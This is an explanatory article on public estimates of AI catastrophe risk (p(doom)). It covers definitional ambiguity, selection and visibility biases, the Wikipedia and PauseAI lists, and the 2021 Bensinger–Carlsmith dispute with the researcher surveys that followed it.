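# Social pressure and selective visibility in public estimates of AI catastrophe risk

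## How a published risk estimate can differ from what people believe

People who build, study or write about artificial intelligence often estimate the probability that it will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. This estimate is usually called p(doom). The term began as shorthand in the rationalist community, a loose network of writers and programmers interested in reasoning under uncertainty. Newspapers picked it up in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and several eminent computer scientists began to warn about AI in public. Published estimates range from far below 1% to above 99%.

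These figures can be read as a poll of informed opinion only if the people who give numbers mean them, and if the people whose numbers circulate resemble the much larger group who hold views but never publish them. Either condition can fail without the other. A person's credence is the probability they privately assign to a claim. Their stated estimate is the probability they give when asked or when writing, and it may be higher or lower than their credence.

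### One label, several probabilities

Some of the spread in published figures comes from differences in definition rather than candour. Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists different questions that people answer when they give a probability of doom: whether AI will kill everyone within five to ten years, whether it will do so within 80 to 200 years, whether humanity will die shortly after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work), and whether it will die shortly after the arrival of superintelligence. Some people also include nuclear war and climate change. A commenter under King's post imagined two people, Alice and Bob, who both think AI will very likely take power away from humans and both doubt that it will kill everyone. Alice says 90% because she counts the loss of power as doom, while Bob says 5%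 because he doesn't, and they wrongly conclude that they disagree about AI.

One person can give very different estimates depending on which outcome is being estimated. In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published a set of estimates, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* breaks down. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the building of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in that period. These outcomes overlap. The 20% consists of 11 percentage points for deaths through takeover and 9 for deaths by other routes, such as a more destructive war. The 46% consists of the full 22 points for takeover, the same 9 for other deaths, and 15 for everything else that could go permanently wrong. A journalist could accurately report either 20% or 46% as Christiano's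 p(doom).

Overlooking a condition can distort a risk estimate as much as misreading a definition. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives this century, and a 50% chance that it does. If she is counting only catastrophes caused by AGI, her unconditional estimate is 20%. Time limits also matter, since the chance of a disaster by 2050 can't exceed the chance of the same disaster by 2100. One participant in the discussion under *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* said his main complaint about the term was its ambiguity, and that he instead works with risks that depend on stated circumstances, such as whether the leading AI company has a three-year lead over its rivals.

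### From a private belief to a public figure

Even when everyone answers the same question, an estimate passes through four stages before it reaches a reader. Someone enters the field, decides to offer an estimate, and chooses what figure to state, and then others repeat it. A different bias can enter at each stage.

People's views on AI risk affect whether they choose to work in AI. A person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million has little reason to spend a career preventing it, so AI safety researchers will tend to be more worried than equally well-informed people in other fields. At companies that build AI, the effect may be the opposite, because people who expect AI to kill everyone mostly don't apply, though some do in the hope of making it safer. Even if every researcher states exactly what they believe, their average estimate will still reflect who chose to become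 a researcher.

Most people in any field never publish a risk estimate, and those who do may be unusual. They may enjoy controversy, have tenure, have thought about the question longer than their colleagues, or have been asked for an estimate on a podcast. In surveys, the same problem is called non-response bias, which arises when people who answer differ from people who don't.

Next, people choose what to say. Shading means stating a figure above or below one's credence because of how others will receive it. Most accusations of dishonesty concern this stage, the only one of the four at which an individual misreports anything.

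Last, reporters, editors and compilers of lists decide which estimates to repeat. An estimate of 90% makes a livelier headline than one of 5%. They also favor famous people and people who give a number, since a scientist who says the question makes no sense can't go into a table of percentages. Visibility bias is the gap between all the estimates people hold and the ones that they volunteer and others repeat.

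### Saying what others approve of

Psychologists call the pressure behind shading social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that one expects others to approve of. The psychologist Delroy Paulhus divided it into impression management, in which a person knows the honest answer and adjusts it for the audience, and self-deception, in which the person has come to believe the more comfortable answer.

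Anonymity can reduce impression management in p(doom) estimates, but it does not reduce self-deception, which changes the belief itself. A researcher who believes the risk is 40% but tells a parliamentary committee 20% may well write 40% on an anonymous form. A researcher who has talked herself into 20%, because a higher number would make her job at an AI company hard to live with, will write 20% on any form. Similarly, a campaigner who has talked himself up to 60% because his life's work assumes the danger will write 60%.

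The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for people misstating what they want because they perceive pressure from others. Listeners judge public opinion by what they hear, so each misstatement adds to the pressure on the next speaker. Kuran's concept is about wants, but the same thing can happen with beliefs such as a p(doom). Researchers who privately think 40% but hear their colleagues say 10% or 20% will think they are outliers and lower the number they give. This can last for years, then end quickly once a few respected people speak up. A fast rise in a field's published estimates therefore doesn't by itself show whether people changed their minds or started saying what they already believed.

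### A hundred researchers

An invented example with 100 researchers shows how these biases interact. Fifty believe the probability of catastrophe is 5% and fifty believe it is 40%, so their mean belief is 22.5%. Those who believe 5% always report 5%.

| Who speaks | What the worried half says | Mean that the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 40% | 22.5% |
| All 100 | 20% | 12.5% |
| 10 calm, 20 worried | 40% | 28.3% |
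| 15 calm, 35 worried | 30% | 22.5% |

In the second row, shading alone lowers the visible mean by ten points. In the third row, everyone is candid, but the mean is too high because worried researchers are twice as likely to speak. If newspapers then repeat, without falsehood, each worried researcher's figure twice as often as each calm researcher's, the average that reaches readers rises to 33%.

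The last row matters most because its two biases cancel out. Half the field stays silent, and seven in ten of those who speak come from the worried half, which raises the average. But each of those worried speakers understates their risk estimate by ten percentage points, which lowers the average by the same amount, so the published average exactly equals the true value.

This holds for other numbers too. If *q* is the share of speakers who come from the worried half and *y* is the figure they state, the visible mean is 5(1 − *q*) + *yq*. It equals 22.5 whenever *q* = 17.5 / (*y* − 5), so *q* is one half when *y* is 40, seven tenths when *y* is 30, and seven eighths when *y* is 25. One observed average can't determine both *q* and *y*, so its plausibility can't prove or disprove that speakers are candid. For example, the 12.5% in the second row would also appear if everyone were candid and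 only 3 of every 14 speakers came from the worried half.

To get further, an investigator needs separate evidence on each unknown. Comparing people who answered with those who did not provides evidence about *q*, while asking the same people the same question with and without an audience provides evidence about *y*.

### Motives in both directions

People can have several reasons to state a low figure. A researcher who says 60% risks sounding like a doomsayer, while 5% sounds sober. People who want to advise governments have to stay inside the Overton window, the range of positions a person can voice in politics without losing credibility. Employees owe their companies some discretion, occasionally by contract. People may also worry that a frightening number might cause panic, lead to bad laws, or persuade a rival country to race. In 2021, a commenter under *Draft report on existential risk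 from power-seeking AI* was already arguing that public estimates were lower than what researchers believed.

There are about as many incentives to publish a high estimate as a low one. A high figure makes the speaker's work more important, and it can help a charity raise money or a writer find readers. A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which will appeal to some investors and customers. King thinks many people now also use a high p(doom) to signal that they belong to a group, though he labels his whole essay speculation, informed by many arguments on Twitter.

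One person may face both sets of pressures in the same week, for example at a government hearing and among like-minded friends. Someone who finds an estimate absurd can always suggest a motive for it, such as timidity for 2% or fundraising for 80%, so the existence of a motive is only weak evidence that the estimate differs from what the person believes.

Two sets of figures may also differ for innocent reasons. The questions may differ in the ways described above. The two groups may actually disagree about the risk, as a safety institute and a university machine learning department might. A person may defer to colleagues and give a number closer to theirs than their own reasoning supports. People also change their minds, so a 2026 figure may differ from a 2023 one because AI progressed quickly in between. Some people may have no settled credence, and may say 33% one day and 66% another without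 any new evidence. The case that someone is shading their estimate is strong only when they answer the same question differently for different audiences at about the same time.

### What other fields have found

Climate science allows a partial test of the downward pressure because its forecasts can be checked against later measurements. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, proposed that scientists lean toward the less alarming estimate, a habit they called "erring on the side of least drama". They collected earlier comparisons between outcomes and the projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The panel's 2001 report projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006. The temperature increase was in the upper part of the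 projected range. There are exceptions, such as the panel's first report, which over-predicted both warming and sea-level rise.

Fear of being wrong would not by itself bias estimates in one direction, but Brysse and colleagues argue that overstating a danger harms a scientist more than understating it. Their example is from February 1992, when NASA scientists warned that a major ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and conservative newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman then promised that the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough.

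The paper's most direct evidence that scientists' public estimates differ from their beliefs is an interview with Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole. He suggested that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than the ones in the IPCC's reports. This is one man's impression, so it can't support much. The paper also describes a form of caution that doesn't require anyone to understate a belief. The IPCC's 2007 report projected a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100 and left out possible rapid changes in the flow of the polar ice sheets, which its authors did not think they could estimate. Individual scientists soon published figures as high as two metres. Several of the report's authors defended the omission as the best judgment possible at the time, and they may be right, but it still gave readers a milder range.

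"Least drama" remains a hypothesis about causes. Forecasts can also fall behind events without social pressure, because a system accelerates in ways that models miss. Some climate scientists also reject the broader claim that their field underestimated climate change. In Science Feedback's review *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, Alexis Berg of Harvard wrote that projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s.

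Economics supplies a finding about the pull of publicity. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, modelled professional forecasters who all have the same information and the same beliefs. In the working-paper version, a forecaster who predicts the value *x* can expect a wage of

*w*\* − *s*(*μ* − *x*)² + *bP* · *f*(*x*) / *n*(*x*)

Here *w*\* is a base wage, *μ* is the average outcome that everyone expects, *f*(*x*) is the probability that *x* comes true, *n*(*x*) is the number of forecasters who predict it, and *P* is the value of the publicity for being right. The weights *s* and *b* are how much the employer cares about accuracy and about publicity. The middle term lowers the wage as a forecast moves away from *μ*. The last term is larger when fewer forecasters pick the same number, because those who are right share the publicity. If the employer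 cares only about accuracy, everyone forecasts *μ*. When only publicity matters, the forecasts spread out until they match the probability distribution, so an observer sees disagreement even though the forecasters all hold the same beliefs.

Laster and colleagues tested the idea on 1,197 year-ahead forecasts of American economic growth, published in the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* between 1976 and 1995. Independent forecasters, whose business depends on their reputations, deviated from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points. Forecasters at industrial corporations, which use the forecasts for internal planning, deviated by 0.37 points. Laster and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is indirect. They did not observe what the forecasters privately believed, and the independents may have deviated more because they use more unusual methods.

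Forecasts deviated from the consensus in both directions. The type of employer explained about 10% of the variation in the size of these deviations, but less than 1% when high and low deviations could cancel out. In the model, when many forecasts are high, some forecasters have a reason to go low, so the average stays roughly unbiased even though individuals exaggerate.

The desire for attention may not spread estimates of catastrophe risk so evenly. If most stated estimates are near 5%, a person who wants to stand out can go only about five points lower but about 95 points higher, so the same desire would raise the average. Economic forecasts are also checked against official growth figures every January. A p(doom) of 10% can't be checked this way, because humanity's survival to the end of the century would be only weak evidence against it, and nobody would be alive to check it after extinction.

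## Lists of p(doom) figures and which estimates reach the public

Anyone comparing p(doom) figures will probably start from either the table in Wikipedia's article on the term or the *List of p(doom) values* kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. Researchers have also used both lists as data.

### Who is on the lists

Wikipedia's table of p(doom) estimates had 39 names in autumn 2026. Editors add a name when they find a public remark to cite. At least 15 of the 39 figures come from podcasts or other recorded conversations, including four from a single show, *Doom Debates*. Several others come from posts on X. Listing doesn't require expertise. The table includes the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, as well as a venture capitalist, two technology journalists and the live streamer Destiny.

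Nine of the entries have no date, and half of the other 30 figures are from before 2025. The table dates the 5–50% estimate from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, to May 2025, but that is when an editor looked up the source. Legg gave the figure in an online interview in 2011.

PauseAI's page lists p(doom) figures for 22 people and four surveyed groups, alongside five other dangers for comparison, such as Russian roulette and a gunshot wound to the chest. PauseAI chooses the names, which include its founder, Joep Meindertsma. The entries have no dates, and some job descriptions are out of date. Lina Khan, for example, still appears as head of the US Federal Trade Commission. The page now begins with the highest figure, but an earlier test version began with the lowest and had no comparison risks. Eighteen of the 22 people are also in Wikipedia's table, so the two lists can't corroborate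 each other.

PauseAI warns that people use different definitions of p(doom) and often give no time limit. The definitions in Wikipedia's footnotes vary widely. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gives more than 10% for human extinction within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute, gives 50%, assuming someone builds superintelligence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's 5–50% covers every scenario in which humans doom themselves and AI plays a causal role.

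Some entries aren't estimates. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both declined to give a number, but editors listed each of them at ">0%". Altman had called the risk "big enough to take seriously", and Hassabis had called it "worth researching really carefully". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, appears at 10–90% because of a 2022 essay in which he discussed a scenario where very powerful AI arrives soon. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover under 10% or over 90%, because he found those views overconfident.

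### A median of 20%

Of Wikipedia's 39 entries, 16 are single numbers, 14 are ranges, and nine are bounds such as ">80%", so calculating a median requires some choices. One reasonable approach is to use the midpoint of each range (17.5% for "10–25%"), the stated limit of each bound, and the lower of Hinton's two figures, and to leave out Altman and Hassabis. The resulting 37 numbers run from 0% to above 99.9%, with a median of 20%.

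The median is 20% if each range is counted at its midpoint, 10% if each is counted at its bottom end, and 30% if each is counted at its top. Using Hinton's higher figure instead of his lower one raises the midpoint median to 27.5%. The middle of PauseAI's list falls between the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander, so its median is somewhere between Bengio's 20% and Meindertsma's 40%.

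None of these medians comes from a survey. A survey defines a population, asks everyone it reaches the same question, and reports how many people didn't answer. The lists have no defined population, so nobody can say what share of it is missing. If ten more people told a journalist they put the risk at 1%, and Wikipedia's editors added them, the median would drop from 20% to 12%. Such people are easy to find. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of published AI researchers, reported median answers of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

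### From a list to a research paper

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, took nine estimates from PauseAI's page, eight from individuals and one from a group of forecasters. They split the route to catastrophe into four steps. Transformative AI, which outperforms people at every economically valuable task, arrives within a set period with probability *p*₁. It takes over the main decisions with probability *p*₂. Its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability *p*₃. If they don't, *p*₄ is the probability that nobody can correct them when they go wrong later. Then

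*p*(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

With all four components at one half, the first term is 12.5% and the second is 6.25%, which add up to about 19%. Growiec and Prettner place this total beside Bengio's 20%. They chose the component values to produce totals close to the published figures, and they warn readers not to attribute those values to the people named.

Their use of the list still loses information. They write that p(doom) typically refers to human extinction within this century, though many of PauseAI's figures cover other outcomes or have no time limit. Their table lists Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, at "<0.01%", but their text gives his estimate as "a confident 0%". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a 2023 post by LeCun for a figure of under 1%, a limit a hundred times higher than the table's. Both lists add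 that LeCun thinks an asteroid is more likely to wipe out humanity, so somebody may have converted that remark into the 0.01% figure.

Selective visibility in the list does little damage to Growiec and Prettner's economic analysis, because the analysis doesn't depend on an average of the listed estimates. They decline to say what the true probability of catastrophe is. Instead, they ask how much risk a benevolent planner should accept in exchange for faster growth, and how much the planner should pay to remove that risk.

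A selected list is more misleading when it appears next to a survey. In an appendix to their textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) report that AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a mean extinction risk of 14.4% within 100 years, "but individual estimates range from effectively zero to near certainty". They then list estimates from twelve named people, crediting the figures to Wikipedia, PauseAI and another paper. A reader could easily assume that the twelve were survey respondents. Their estimates average about 38%, using midpoints for ranges, which is more than two and a half times the survey's mean. Grey and Segerie caution that time frames, definitions and assumptions differ between the twelve, but they don't mention how these people came to be on a list.

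The same person's figure also changes from one place to the next:

| Person | Wikipedia | Grey and Segerie | Growiec and Prettner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20%, or >50% | 10–20% | 50% |
| Paul Christiano | 50% | 46% | about 50% |
| Holden Karnofsky | 10–90% | 50% | not listed |
| Elon Musk | 10–30% | 10–30% | 10–20% |
| Yann LeCun | <0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01%, or 0% |

Karnofsky's row is the worst of these. He had objected to confidence in either direction, but a textbook gives his view as a point estimate of 50%, presumably because someone took the midpoint of 10% and 90%.

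Some lists keep more of the context behind each estimate. AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts about AI, records the event each estimate refers to and often a deadline. It therefore lists two estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10% for an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120, and 20% for humanity not surviving in charge of its future if something more intelligent appears this century. Wikipedia lists only a 10% estimate for him. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* shows ranges as ranges and flags people who build or fund AI systems. This added context doesn't make up for the absence of people who never gave a figure.

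### Who gives a number

In spring 2026 a user called bardoonii posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI risk is a common subject, that p(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who is asked. The range came from a tool bardoonii had built to search 392 podcast episodes, many from shows about AI safety. The video maker Robert Miles gave the highest estimate, 90–99%. The philosopher William MacAskill was near the bottom at 10–20%, which the post described as among the lowest estimates "in serious circles".

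Readers objected that people who appear on AI safety podcasts, or who use the term p(doom) at all, lean toward high numbers, and bardoonii agreed. Critics such as LeCun and Andrew Ng rarely appear on those shows, and when they do, they tend to dispute the premise instead of giving a percentage. bardoonii also accepted that the title implied a complete range, called the line about serious circles "sloppy", and asked for episodes with guests below 5%.

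The post has a second weakness, which the discussion didn't mention: two of its estimates don't match Wikipedia. It lists Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, at around 20%, while Wikipedia lists him at 70–80%. It also attributes an estimate of about 10% to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Wikipedia cites the podcaster Lex Fridman's interview with Pichai for a 10% estimate but attributes it to Fridman, so the search may have picked up his number instead of Pichai's.

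People who think the risk is negligible have little occasion to say so in public. Podcasts about AI risk seldom invite them, and an article arguing that nothing will happen is hard to sell. They tend to publish when someone provokes them. Liam Robins, a blogger who is on neither list, published a p(doom) of 3.38% in 2025 after a live debate with Liron Shapira, who hosts *Doom Debates* and describes himself as a doomer. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) explains why he raised his estimate a year later.

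Other people refuse on principle. Müller and Bostrom met such a refusal in the early 2010s, when they asked experts by what year machines would reach human-level intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI research, replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the paper on that survey, reports that Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email, and that three answered.

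Some pessimists, like some sceptics, object to p(doom) estimates. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say in a note on the page *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* that they "have concerns with the practice of trying to assign a 'p(doom)'". Wikipedia still lists Yudkowsky at above 95%. A famous pessimist who dislikes the question has usually said enough elsewhere for an editor to supply a number, while an obscure sceptic with the same objection is left out of the list.

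Selecting people only by their interest in AI risk can produce a group with unusually high estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event. Before the event, their mean probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, and the median answer was in the 40–60% band. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 had a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. Self-selection explains only part of the difference, because the organisers also reworded the question, offered bands instead of free answers, and asked it more than two years later. But a podcast that draws its guests from people who would attend such an event will get high estimates even if every guest is candid.

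### Extreme figures and respectable ones

Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive may be filtered in a similar way. Someone who expects it in five years has more reason to write a book or give an interview about it than someone who expects it in 200, so early dates should be overrepresented in print. The argument applies only partly to risk estimates, because a flat denial of a danger that famous scientists are warning about is newsworthy in a way that a distant date is not. Wikipedia's table includes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, at 0%, and the software engineer Grady Booch, who compared his p(doom) to the chance that all the oxygen in his room moves to one corner and suffocates him.

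The headlines that Wikipedia's editors cite fit the idea that newspapers prefer high estimates. Business Insider ran one on Roman Yampolskiy's "99.9% chance AI wipes us out". In May 2023 the Independent reported that a "ChatGPT creator", Christiano, saw a 50% chance of doom, a figure close only to his estimate, days earlier, for the broadest of the outcomes he considered. However, editors chose these articles as sources for a number, and nobody has counted how often reporters heard a low figure and left it out.

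Moderate figures such as 10% or 20% may also spread easily, because they sound both worried and sensible. In Wikipedia's table of p(doom) estimates, with ranges counted at their midpoints, 18 of the 37 figures lie between 5% and 30%, while four are at 1% or below and four are at 90% or above. If only extreme estimates spread, fewer would fall in the middle. Musk's 20% got its own headline, and most heads of AI companies who give numbers stay between 5% and 30%.

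The speakers' fame may explain much of this, even if no one prefers moderate estimates. *Stop talking about p(doom)* observes that people worried about AI celebrate when someone in power adopts their vocabulary. Khan's 15% would probably have gone unnoticed if she hadn't been running a federal agency when she gave it.

A crude way to separate the two is to look at the least famous people on the list. If moderate estimates spread because they sound respectable, giving one should help a little-known person get onto the list. Seven of the people in Wikipedia's table have no photograph, a rough sign that they are less well known. Their median estimate is 75%, while the median of the other 30 is about 16%. Less famous specialists therefore seem to need a high estimate to be listed, whereas public figures can be listed with almost any. But the sample is tiny, and the seven work mainly on AI safety,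 where people may simply believe the risk is higher.

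## The 2021 dispute over low public estimates and the surveys that followed

Today's lists of p(doom) figures have a higher median than surveys of AI researchers, but in 2021 Rob Bensinger complained that public estimates were too low. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit whose staff tend to be more pessimistic than other AI safety researchers. He made the complaint in an online argument about one report, then ran a survey to check part of his claim. Others brought a second survey and a database of published estimates into the discussion, which became an attempt to measure whether researchers say less in public than they believe.

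### Carlsmith's 5%

On 28 April 2021 Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy posted a draft report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI risk a priority. Carlsmith (2021) estimated a 5% chance that AI systems seeking power against their makers' intentions would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential.

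The report breaks this danger into six steps. It becomes possible to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their strategic position. People have strong incentives to build them. Safe versions are much harder to make than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use. Some of the unsafe systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. This loss amounts to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave the steps about difficulty, damage and loss of power probabilities of 40%, 65% and 40%, each assuming the earlier steps had happened. Those three multiply to about 10%, and the other three to about one half, which gives an overall estimate of 5%.

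He was unsure of this number. In the comments under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he pointed to a footnote in which the result ranged from about 0.1% with optimistic inputs to about 40% with pessimistic ones. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

Bensinger thought 5% was much too low, partly because it implied 95% confidence that no such disaster would happen, which seemed to him far more than anyone could justify. He also suspected that multiplying the probabilities of a long chain of steps makes an estimate too low, since a catastrophe might happen by a route that skips one of them. Carlsmith replied that he didn't think such routes made up more than about half of the risk.

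More broadly, Bensinger wrote that effective altruists had a record of "low-balling" AI risk in public. He thought this happened when someone started with an estimate such as 25% or 70%, worried that quoting it would make them look like a crackpot, and looked for a way to justify 1–10% instead, so that they could call a disaster unlikely but well worth preventing. He said that he didn't know whether Carlsmith had done this, and that it was rude to open a conversation by guessing at someone's psychology. Anonymity would not correct the estimates of people who had come to believe their own justification.

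Only one of Bensinger's three examples is a published probability of catastrophe. Another is Karnofsky's 2016 statement that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was "at least 10%", which is a forecast of the technology's arrival rather than its effects. Bensinger objected that Karnofsky gave only a lower limit, which readers would remember as his estimate. Bensinger also cited an early draft of a 2019 essay by Christiano. The draft's phrasing had led journalists to conclude that a sudden or violent AI takeover was fairly unlikely.

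The remaining example came from 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. In 2017 it put the risk of a severe, even existential, catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years at 1–10%. Bensinger compared this with his own prediction from the same year, made after private correspondence with researchers. He expected at least 80% of the AI safety researchers at five leading organisations to give more than a 10% chance that unsolved technical problems would permanently and drastically reduce the value of the future. If he was right, 80,000 Hours was giving prospective researchers a credible range that excluded the views of most of the field, without mentioning the disagreement. But Bensinger also thought that the charity was mainly reporting what its own staff believed, and that most of them would probably have given less than 10%.

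Other readers objected to the 5% without raising the question of candour. On the website LessWrong, where Carlsmith had also posted *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a commenter named Daniel argued that Carlsmith would surely accept at least a 10% chance that someone would build the relevant kind of AI by 2035. If it came that early, Daniel thought, there would be little time to make it safe, so the chance of catastrophe would be about 50%. Together, those figures already give a 5% risk by 2035, so the total by 2070 must be higher. Carlsmith disputed the 50%, because the two disagreed about how AI would develop. Another commenter pointed out that the 5% covered only one kind of AI catastrophe and asked for an estimate covering all kinds, because a narrow category can give readers a false sense of security.

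Carlsmith partly accepted Bensinger's point about candour. He agreed that the cautious course was to focus on the higher estimates, and said he might revise the report to make them more prominent. But he distinguished between deciding what to prepare for and stating a best guess. People can lowball a best guess to avoid sounding alarmist, or highball it to err on the side of caution. He had tried to do neither, though he admitted that biases in both directions are hard to remove. He also doubted Bensinger's description of the field outside MIRI, because it didn't fit what he had heard from specialists while writing the report.

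In a note dated May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. This need not mean that he had understated his real view in 2021. He had said then that 5% might be too low, 10% was well inside the range he gave, and he had since had another year to watch AI progress.

### Forty-four confidential answers

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, offered to bet against Bensinger's claim that at least 80% of safety researchers would put the risk above 10%. They discussed it by email, and in May 2021 Bensinger surveyed safety researchers. He invited about 117 people from MIRI, OpenAI, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, along with some who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four (38%) replied.

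The survey had two main questions, both about the chance that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The first was about this happening because humanity does too little technical AI safety research; the mean answer was about 30% and the median 20%. The second was about it happening because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended; the mean answer was about 40% and the median 30%.

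Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety and strategy researchers at five organisations would give more than 10% on the research question. Of the 19 who named one of those organisations as their employer, 11 (58%) did. He wrote that views had probably shifted since 2017, but that the result also cast doubt on his original claim. Five of the other eight answered exactly 10%, so 16 of the 19 (84%) gave 10% or more, and a prediction worded that way would have been correct. The answers also give some support to Carlsmith's doubts about the field outside MIRI, since all five MIRI respondents gave more than 10% but only six of the other 14 did.

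The answers to the question about intentions also depended heavily on where people worked:

| Employer named | People | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% |
| Another organisation | 22 | 28% | 26% |
| None | 16 | 45% | 35% |

The table leaves out a 44th person, who gave ranges of 10–50% and 10–90% and explained that their credences were too unstable for a single number. Several others were almost as unsure. One wrote that a few more hours of thought, or a change of mood, could move their answers by tens of percentage points.

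Bensinger removed the respondents' names and shuffled their answers before publishing them. This made the survey confidential rather than anonymous, because he knew who had given each answer but readers did not. Confidentiality protects a researcher who fears looking like a crackpot in a newspaper, but not one who fears disappointing the surveyor. Bensinger was known to consider the risk high, and he acknowledged that this might have biased the answers upward.

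After he published the results, a commenter suggested that biases in both directions could explain the gap between the public estimates and the survey. The commenter put Carlsmith, 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky and an older survey at about 3%, and safety researchers at about 30%. In the commenter's view, people in the 3% group give low figures to protect the credibility of their name, organisation or field, while those in the 30% group chose their careers because they were already severely worried. The commenter added that concern had risen generally because of progress in deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI.

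The explanation is plausible, but the 3% group is partly an artefact of comparing figures that measure different things. Karnofsky's figure wasn't a probability of catastrophe, and Carlsmith's covered only one kind of disaster before 2070, while Bensinger's survey set no deadline. Some of the gap between 3% and 30% would remain even if everyone had been candid and nobody had chosen a career because of their views.

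### A survey with lower answers

Another survey of much the same field had already found lower figures. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett contacted 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020 and received 75 replies, a response rate of 56%. Their post concentrates on which kinds of catastrophe the researchers considered most likely, but one of the three gave the overall estimates in a comment under Bensinger's results. The mean estimate for an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time was 23% and the median was 10%. For the next 50 years, the mean was 12% and the median 5%. Individual estimates ran from 0.1% to 100%, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*.

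The mean answer to their question was 17 points lower than the mean for Bensinger's question about intentions, and the median was a third as high. Their question should have produced higher answers than his, because it also counted deliberate misuse of AI and wars in which AI played a decisive part.

MIRI employees explain part of the difference. They made up five of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey, but only one of 43 in the other. This was because Bensinger invited more of them, not because they were especially keen to answer, since they were also about 15% of the people he invited. Those 27 people gave a mean of 37% on the question about intentions. Giving MIRI the same small weight that it had in the other survey would lower this to 29%, which is much closer to 23%. MIRI employees explain less of the gap between the medians. The 22 people who named another employer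 still had a median of 26%, compared with 10% in the survey by Clarke and colleagues.

The groups also differed in other ways. Clarke and colleagues didn't survey OpenAI or DeepMind, and they included several smaller institutes and more governance researchers. Leaving out OpenAI can't explain their lower result, because the six OpenAI respondents in Bensinger's survey gave a mean of only 21%, and none of his respondents named DeepMind as their employer. Clarke and colleagues also sought people who had taken time to form their own views on the risk, while Bensinger accepted anyone who did a lot of research on long-term AI topics. He guessed that their criterion might include people who had thought carefully about the risk but worked mainly in another area, such as biosecurity.

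Wording could also have made Bensinger's figures higher. A future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been sounds more likely than an existential catastrophe, although the two surveys used these phrases for roughly the same thing. When a reader asked whether losing a tenth of the future's value would count, Bensinger said that for him it would, whereas Toby Ord's definition requires most of humanity's potential to be gone. One respondent who answered 50% to the question about intentions said the answer would be more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. Another answered 20% as a compromise between two readings, one in which humanity destroys the world and one in which the future is wonderful but could have been far better.

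The two surveys also collected answers differently. Bensinger's had a blank where respondents could enter any probability. Clarke and colleagues offered a list from 0.0001% to 100%, with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger argued that people infer from so many low options that low answers are normal. On his screen, reaching 65% required scrolling down three pages. The list helped distinguish 0.01% from 1%, which matters a great deal to someone who considers the risk remote, but it may have nudged others toward lower answers.

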